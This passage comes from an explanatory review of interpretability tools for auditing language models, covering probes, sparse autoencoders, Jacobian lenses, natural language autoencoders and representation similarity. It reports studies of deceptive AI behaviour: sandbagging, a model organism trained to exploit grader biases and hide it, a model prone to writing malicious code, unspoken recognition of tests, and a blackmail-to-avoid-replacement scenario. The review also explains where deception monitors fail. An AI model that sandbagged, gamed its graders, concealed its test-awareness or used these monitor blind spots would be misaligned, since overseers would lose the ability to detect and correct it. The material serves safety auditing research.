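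Most of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, which the models had taken from earlier training on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a model of the same design with random initial embeddings and ordinary training data, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. This is a particular problem in a base model, whose training text touches on almost every subject, so an auditor can expect to find many properties in it that have little to do with any one behaviour.

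Testing for use requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues remove a property from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its job. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the direction it found, train a new probe on what is left, delete that direction too, and stop when no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w, the deletion is

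h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the earlier example, the photograph of a cat had activations (2, 1, 5) and a score of 2.0 along the furriness direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Deleting furriness gives (2, 1, 5) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5), which scores 0.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. When the word to be predicted was visible in the input, BERT named it correctly about 94% of the time. Deleting directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

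| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

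The probe for phrase starts did well, but deleting the property made no difference to BERT's predictions. The broad parts of speech are the clearest case of a property that BERT uses, because deleting them harmed its predictions and deleting random directions did little harm. The evidence for grammatical role is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because the deletion removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions was almost as destructive. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

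### What an intervention leaves open

The deleted directions may also carry information other than the property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving BERT the true labels back as extra input and retraining the part that predicts words. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech, which suggests that little else was missing. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical role, so the deletion had removed other useful information too.

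A null result is also hard to interpret because the method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinearly encoded copy of the property would survive. Earlier layers may also have already used the phrase boundaries. Auditors can instead add a feature, which is called steering. If an auditor adds a direction at ten times its natural strength and the answers change, the later layers respond to it at that strength, but they may not respond to the amounts that occur in normal use.

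Even the results of a successful intervention apply only to the checkpoint and inputs tested. Deleting the exam feature from a base model can show that the model uses it to continue text, but not that the feature will affect the fine-tuned assistant's behavior.

### When the probe has picked up a different cue

In most collections of examples, the property of interest comes with others, like the numbered questions in exam papers, and the probe may rely on those instead. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why the wrong cue often wins. The usual penalty on large weights amounts to

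Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the activations along direction k and vₖ is how heavily the probe relies on that direction once all directions are on the same scale. Relying on a direction with a variance of 100 costs a hundredth as much as relying equally on one with a variance of 1. Obvious properties such as layout or topic may well cause large variations in the activations, so the probe gets them cheaply.

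Holstege and colleagues' remedy, whitening, rescales the activations before training so that they vary equally in every direction. They tried it on photographs in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 points, but it made no significant difference on a language task in which the misleading cue was the presence of words like "not". They acknowledge that the method assumes the high-variance feature is the misleading one, which need not be true.

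### How well safety probes generalise

Researchers have tested for this problem most in probes for deception and harmful requests, which consistently perform worse on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data and lost between 15 and 99 points on other datasets. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best result on two new datasets combined was 0.722.

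The scores behind that average differed greatly between the two datasets. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one, and none scored above 0.706 on the other. In the training data and the easier test set, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers, and only the instructions before them differed. In the harder set, the deception was in the answer itself. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise instructions to deceive rather than deception in general.

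Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which answered factual questions under instructions to tell the truth or to lie. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the two sizes where Kumar separated these cases, the probe scored them as highly as the real lies. The simpler reading is that the probe detects the instruction, though it may detect an intention to deceive, as Kumar suggests.

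A probe trained on these questions and tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs had an AUROC of 0.147 on the largest model. This is far below chance, so the probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Kumar also concludes that deception isn't encoded as a single direction, because a probe restricted to the direction of greatest variation reached only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, since that direction may not be the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers, and an ordinary linear probe with a near-perfect score also uses a single direction. The probes' failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence that no single direction covers every kind of deception.

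Training probes on more varied data can help a lot. On the 27-billion-parameter model, Kumar's probes dropped to chance when the model answered in unusual styles, such as slang or pirate speech. After training on four such styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others.

A probe can also fail on new data when the layer does contain the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on activations from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in role-playing scenarios. When they tested it on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), it scored 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869 using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. The layer therefore contained the distinction, but training on role-play had produced a direction that worked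 only for role-play.

Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each of the 100 directions from its most extreme examples, and kept the 19 that seemed most likely to generalise. On a test in which a model hides insider trading, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. They did not test whether deleting any of these directions changed the model's behaviour.

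An auditor looking for a rare behaviour may not have varied examples to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty with between one and ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples rather than an equally small number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. The extra negative examples hardly helped on text messages instead of emails, so these probes mainly get better at detecting examples similar to those the auditor already has.

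### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe that does no better than chance shows only that this kind of probe failed, at this layer, on these examples. Suppose a layer encodes two yes-or-no facts along separate directions, and the auditor wants to know whether the facts agree. The agreeing cases lie in opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two corners. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, built an artificial example of this, in which a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a quadratic probe, which can also multiply activations together, was right every time.

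Some safety properties depend on whether two features match. For example, a response is wrong if the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the auditor has to compare harmfulness with refusal. Lee and Kondor combined the scores of a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe. A linear combination had an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic combination had an AUROC of 0.976.

Although linear probes can fail completely, they often work on transformers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that this is because the architecture requires information to be linearly readable. Much of the information passed between parts of a transformer goes through linear steps. The final step that scores possible next tokens and the step in which attention copies information between tokens each multiply the residual stream by a fixed matrix of weights. When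 such a step reads a feature from the residual stream vector h, its output is w · h, where w is the same in every context. Anything in h at right angles to w has no effect on that output, so the information the step uses must always lie along the same direction, or in the same small set of directions if it reads several.

They tested the idea with direct and indirect references. The activations for "France", for example, should point in the same direction as those for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the activations for a category's name were closer to those for indirect references to that category than to those for indirect references to other categories in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset.

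The theorem applies only when a linear step can read the feature. A multilayer perceptron can combine features in ways that no single direction captures. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division with remainders and replaced its linear output step with a perceptron. In some runs the model was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. An auditor relying on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at the task.

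### Which layer to probe

Alain and Bengio's results suggest probing the last layers, but their networks had been trained on the same classes that the probes predicted. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes on models with broader training. In nine language models, the best place to probe was usually between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. They recommend probing the rescaled copy of the residual stream that enters the perceptron at 60% depth, where probes were on average 2.4 points more accurate than at the final layer. The residual stream itself was less dependable at the same depth, with accuracy changes between −1.1 and +1.3 points.

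The best depth also depends on the data. With image models, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean pictures and tested them on corrupted ones. The best layer was earlier when the corruption was worse. They also found that, before fine-tuning, a model's middle layers were best for images very different from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, accuracy on these images rose all the way to the final layers. If language models behave the same way, the best layer to probe in a base model may not be the best one after fine-tuning.

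These were mostly tests of classification by subject or sentiment, so 60% depth is only a starting point for safety features. Kumar's estimate of the best depth for detecting deception in the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 had a margin of error from 3% to 94% of the network. Trying every layer and reporting the highest test score exaggerates the result, so the auditor should choose the layer on one set of examples and report the score on another.

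### When a probe works on another model

A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another, because the same property can lie along a different direction. Lee and Kondor consider the ideal case where two models give identical output scores for every input. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the models' final-layer activations differ only by a reversible linear map and a shift, so every linear probe on one model's final layer has an exact counterpart on the other's.

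Real models are only roughly alike, so the researchers estimated the translation between two models by running the same unlabelled texts through both. They moved 11 safety probes from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. The toxicity probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on the original model, 0.952 on a smaller model from the same family and 0.926 on Mistral-7B, which is from a different developer. But the AUROC of the probe for attempts to get round a model's safeguards fell from 0.974 on the original model to 0.669 on Mistral-7B.

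The translation uses only the directions that at least one probe in the set depends on. For a concept outside the set, the auditor can calculate how much of its direction the set covers. With a smaller set of eight probes, coverage for privacy violations was only 1.4%, and the translated probe reached about 0.68 on both target models. Translating all the activations worked better, reaching 0.952 and 0.929, so the advantage of the restricted version is that it warns the auditor when coverage is low, not that it is more accurate. The proof doesn't cover a base model and the assistant made from it, because post-training changes the outputs on purpose, so the auditor has to measure how well probes transfer between them.

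### What a probe-based audit should report

Accuracy on held-out examples from the same collection is not enough. For the exam feature, an audit should report at least four more things:

- A baseline from a classifier that sees only the text and from the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If word counts alone separate exams from other documents, the probe has shown little about the model.
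- A control with the same probe and deliberately uninformative labels, arranged so that the likeliest shortcut still works. The audit should give the selectivity or the two code lengths.
- The score on a collection from another source, such as spoken exams without numbering and ordinary documents full of numbered lists. It should come separately for each collection, since an average can hide a complete failure.
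- The effect on the model's output of deleting or adding the direction, next to the effect of doing the same with random directions.

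## Can an auditor find features without knowing in advance what to look for?

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so the auditor has to think of a property before testing for it. An auditor who looks for "this text is an exam" would not find "graders like recipes with chocolate in them", an odd belief that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Several methods avoid this problem by starting from the activations and returning a list of features, a list of words or a few paragraphs of description. An auditor should treat the results as leads to check, because each method can miss features that are there and report ones that aren't.

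### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It relies on the idea that a layer can encode many more features than it has numbers, as long as only a few of them are present at once. The network computes

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where h is the layer's activations, f holds the strength of each feature in the dictionary, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, normally with its length fixed at 1. Training needs no labels and minimises

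L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the use of features, and λ sets how heavily.

The photograph of a cat produced the activations (2, 1, 5) in the earlier three-number layer. Suppose the dictionary contains furriness, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a second direction, (0, 0, 1). Using them at strengths 2 and 5 gives (1.2, 1.6, 5), which leaves a squared error of 1. Adding a third direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), at strength 1 would make the reconstruction exact. With λ = 0.1, this lowers the loss from 1.7 to 0.8. With λ = 2, it raises the loss from 15 to 16, so training would tend to leave the third direction out. The loss depends on how strong a feature is, not on how much it matters to the model's behaviour, so the dictionary can omit a weak but important feature.

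The features come without names, so to label one, the auditor runs a lot of text through the model, collects the passages where the feature is strongest, and has a person or another language model describe what they have in common. Like Erhan and colleagues' pictures, these strongest examples reveal little about the weaker ones. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post on the field's recent history, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text logically unrelated to the label. The post adds that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model.

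Anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct remains in h − ĥ, where the auditor has no features to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) also warns of unpredictable gaps. A dictionary captures concepts that appear often in its training text, but it may lack rare concepts and those the model pieced together from many documents. It is also specific to one layer of one checkpoint, so after fine-tuning the auditor would have to measure the reconstruction error again or use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two checkpoints.

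Sparse autoencoders have mostly disappointed on practical tasks. The same blog post reports that they generally failed to outperform simpler methods on tasks such as lie detection. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) it announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. Researchers haven't dropped the method, however. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

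The comparison with probes is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because probes are trained on labelled examples of the feature they have to find. An auditor who has such examples should probably train a probe. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help when nobody has those examples, so they need a different kind of test.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The last step of a language model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step early, at a middle layer k:

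logit lens(hₖ) = softmax(U · norm(hₖ))

Here U has one row of weights per token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The auditor gets a ranked list of tokens, which is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer k. The method needs no training, but it assumes that layer k encodes a word along the same direction as the final layer. This often isn't true in early layers, and the list is then uninterpretable.

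Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The researchers computed how a small change to the residual stream at one token affects the final residual stream at that token and every later one, and averaged the tables over a thousand prompts:

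Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₖ) = softmax(U · norm(Jₖhₖ))

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the output step uses the second as the score for "Paris" (ignoring rescaling). If layer 12 encodes Paris as (3, 0), the logit lens gives it a score of 0. If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J₁₂ turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), which gives Paris a score of 3.

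The average includes later positions, so the lens lists words that the activations tend to make the model produce at some point, even if they are unlikely to come next. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, explains why small changes work better than fitting a line from middle activations to final ones. Activations for basketball usually lead to many associated ideas, and a fitted line would include those as well. A very small change doesn't trigger that later processing, so the lens mostly shows what the layer already encodes.

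On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced words for a bug in code the model was reading and for the function of a protein given only as a sequence. In safety tests, it produced "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the output contained nothing so explicit. It sometimes produced "fake" and "fictional" too, and deleting those representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models with deliberately trained flaws. It produced "reward" and "bias" for one that exploited errors in its grading, and "secretly" and "trick" for one prone to writing malicious code. An auditor would not have needed to suspect either flaw beforehand to obtain these words.

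The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token. The averaging also causes errors, because some positions contribute very noisy values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

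Attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. The invited reviewer replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and reports that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough, which keeps compute low enough to use the method even on very large models. The reviewer still expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives.

An amateur's replication on GPT-2, a family of small base models, failed. It measured how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens, applied to intermediate layers, ranked the token the model finally predicted. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. The logit lens also did better on tokens up to five places ahead, a test that should have favoured the Jacobian lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

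This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens in large models, because the biggest model in the replication had 355 million weights, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test did not look for intermediate concepts that never reach the output. But anyone who plans to audit a small base model should compare both lenses first. The replication also showed that a lens can score well just by listing common tokens. One altered Jacobian lens appeared to win at seven of 11 layers, but its top token across 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as the comma.

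### Single neurons

Each neuron inside a multilayer perceptron applies its own nonlinear function to its input, which makes it a natural unit to inspect, unlike the individual numbers in the residual stream. Researchers tried inspecting neurons early on and largely gave up, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons too soon. The newsletter post *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata attributes the earlier impression that neurons were muddled to "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" rather than to networks packing unrelated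 concepts together. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) reached a related but weaker conclusion, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which would still allow it to do different jobs in different contexts.

Some OpenAI employees greeted Cammarata's post as a historic breakthrough. The newsletter calls it solid but partly overstated. The estimate comes from preliminary audits of one model.

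If this holds up, it would be very useful before fine-tuning. There is no dictionary to train, so there is no reconstruction error. Because a neuron keeps its place in the network when training continues, an auditor could look up the same neuron in both checkpoints and see whether its function had changed. The scale is still daunting, because a model of this size has more than a million such neurons, and the remaining tenth alone would come to over 100,000. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a behaviour.

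### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor still has to interpret lists of features and tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder instead returns readable text. It uses two copies of the model under audit. The verbaliser writes a description of a set of activations, and the reconstructor has to recover the activations from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse.

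The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the activations inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, followed by a linear step that produces the reconstruction. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

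Training from scratch is unstable, because the verbaliser has never seen middle-layer activations in the place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, concentrating on what a language model would need in order to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. The joint training then repeats four steps:

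1. Collect activations from a batch of text, most of it similar to pretraining data.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of them.
3. Adjust the reconstructor to recover the activations more accurately from those descriptions.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style.

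The finished versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the procedure rewards a description for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Some early runs without the summaries did produce garbled text while the score kept rising. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the final descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

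The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are connected to what the model does. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences.

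### What they turned up in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early training checkpoints had sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model switched to Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. In all five conversations the researchers examined, the descriptions referred persistently to the language the model later used and hardly ever to other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect the fine-tuning data, where they found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response still in the original language.

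In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The auditors checked this by tracing how sparse autoencoder features influenced the answer, and found that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Sparse autoencoders were useful here for testing a specific hypothesis that came from the descriptions.

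The most important finding for safety testing concerned evaluation awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it declined without mentioning in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the model as aware of being tested if an automated grader flagged the description of any one of them. The model counted as aware in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned being tested. The grader also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the rate of flagged conversations,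 and steering it away lowered the rate. Making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

The percentages mean little on their own, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. On the blackmail test, the measured percentage was lower than the share of conversations in which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the 50-token sample missed the relevant part of some very long responses. Comparisons between tests are more trustworthy.

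### An automated auditing test

Examples from a real audit are hard to score because nobody knows what the auditors missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known flaw. Its pretraining text included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade language models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

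An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. It succeeded if it discovered the root cause, which was that the model had learned of these biases as documented errors in its grading. The agent could succeed without access to the training data, using only a natural language autoencoder and conversations with the model. It typically elicited an odd answer, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, and found descriptions from the autoencoder that connected the behaviour to known biases of reward models.

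Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement in any set-up. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the quirks. An earlier paper had succeeded with sparse autoencoders, but only when their training text included the documents about the invented study. An auditor could hardly include those documents without already knowing about them.

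When agents could search only the pretraining text, they found the synthetic documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions gave no benefit. Agents did worse when they could also search the post-training data, because they assumed the fault lay there and mostly searched there. The descriptions also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the network's midpoint included the connecting idea, while those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through included specific biases but not the idea.

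This model learned about the biases in pretraining and learned to exploit them later. An auditor who examined it before fine-tuning might have found the knowledge, but would have had no behaviour to connect it with. The knowledge alone would not have distinguished this model from the many harmless ones that know about flaws in grading systems.

### Fluent but wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors are usually related to the text's subject, which makes them harder to spot. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to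 show whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more training may not reduce it.

All these checks concern statements about the input text, which the auditor can read anyway. The auditor mainly wants to know about the model's unspoken reasoning, and there is no text to check that against. A linear probe can do little more than weigh the activations, but the verbaliser is an entire language model and could infer things that the activations don't encode. In the Haiku test, the verbaliser was a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the invented study. Its mentions of the study are good evidence that the model had learned about it, but weaker evidence that the activations under examination encoded it.

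A clear description can also be incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to describe some of its information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. The computation required also limits how much an auditor can read. Each set of activations takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the joint training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

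### How far developers rely on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety soon. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Methods that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

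Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relies on more than interpretability to argue that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Its four grounds are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models received, and the alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

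METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, was not convinced that this is enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

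### Audits of nearly finished models

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 took place shortly before release. Even the early checkpoints that switched languages showed the effects of faulty fine-tuning data, so the model was at least partway through post-training when the auditors examined it. The agents investigated the Haiku model after it had finished training.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the internals of a base model to compare them with those of its post-trained version, not to decide whether post-training should go ahead. They found that post-training gave the internal representations the assistant's point of view. Words for empathy or safety concerns appeared in the lens while the post-trained model was still processing the user's message. When the researchers started an answer that went against the model's preferences and made the model continue it, the lens returned "BUT".

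The tools should work on a base model. The Jacobian lens needs only the model and some text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders appear to transfer from later versions of Claude to the pretrained model, although they did not study this carefully. But many of the most useful findings, such as unspoken suspicion of a test or an intention to mislead a grader, were about an assistant's reactions to its situation. If post-training creates most of those reactions, an auditor will not find them in the base model.

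## How much do intermediate features change during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually changes a network's last layers most and its first layers least. How large the change looks depends on how researchers measure it, and different measures can give very different results for the same layer. The three main measures are a similarity score for all the activations in a layer, the accuracy of a probe before and after fine-tuning, and how much the model's answers change when part of the network is altered.

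### Comparing all the activations at once

A feature can move to another direction without the layer losing any information, so comparing two checkpoints number by number works badly. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) instead run the same inputs through both networks and, for each network, make a table of how similar every input's activations are to every other input's. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables agree.

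Let X hold the activations before fine-tuning, with one row per input, and let Y hold the activations after it. After subtracting each column's average,

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j before fine-tuning and Lᵢⱼ is their similarity afterwards. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

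CKA stays the same if all the activations rotate together or grow by the same factor, but it changes if some directions stretch more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to be sensitive to stretching because a score that stays the same under every reversible linear change can't distinguish between layers with more neurons than there are test inputs.

### Probe accuracy and causal importance

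To measure change with probes, researchers usually train separate probes for the same property on the original and fine-tuned models and compare their accuracies. Each comparison covers one property. It shows whether the property can still be read from the fine-tuned model, but not whether it can still be read along the direction found in the original model.

Causal importance is about what the model uses. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, estimate it for "edges", the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They run a normal input, such as the review "a sometimes tedious film", and a corrupted copy with the word "tedious" masked. The score of an edge is

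S = |average of g · (a − a′)|

where a and a′ are the activations at the receiving end with the normal and the corrupted signal, and g is how much a small change there would affect the model's preference for the right answer over the likeliest wrong one. A high score means that corrupting this one connection should change the answer a lot.

The formula assumes that effects are linear, so Li and colleagues checked it by swapping in the corrupted activations. Doing this to the 400 highest-scoring edges cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The scores do identify important edges, although corrupting 400 random edges is also destructive.

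### How the measures can disagree

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers. The topic number is 10 or −10, depending on the text's subject, and the exam number is 1 or −1, depending on whether the text is an exam. Four inputs cover the four combinations. The table shows three changes that fine-tuning could make to this layer.

| Change to the activations | CKA | New probe for exams | Original probe for exams |
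|---|---|---|---|
| Exam number becomes 0 | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |
| The two numbers swap places | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Topic number shrinks tenfold, exam number grows tenfold | 0.02 | 100% | 100% |

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so it barely changes when the exam feature is lost completely. It also falls almost to zero in a case where both features are still perfectly readable. After the swap, only the original probe fails, because it now reads the topic. None of the measures in the table shows whether later layers use the exam number. A variant of CKA described in *RL's Razor* (2025) counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both sets of activations, so broad differences such as topic should dominate it less.

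Scores from different layers are also hard to compare. Changes in earlier layers carry through to later ones, so a late layer's activations can shift a lot even if its own weights hardly moved. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* (Goerttler and Obermayer, 2024) argues against interpreting the raw scores directly or using them to rank layers by importance. It suggests comparing each score with scores from similar problems, created by randomising the dataset to different degrees. If a layer's CKA falls to 0.6 on both the real data and random data, the drop is weak evidence about what the layer learned. The depth patterns below are therefore better evidence of where activations change than of which layers learned the new task.

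### Early findings on BERT and vision transformers

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing a sentence's grammar. They then probed each model for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and the types of named things. No probe score fell by more than 2.9 points, and the largest change was a 4.4-point gain in recognising phrases after fine-tuning on grammar. By comparison, scores on an untrained copy of BERT were 6 to 41 points lower than on the pretrained one.

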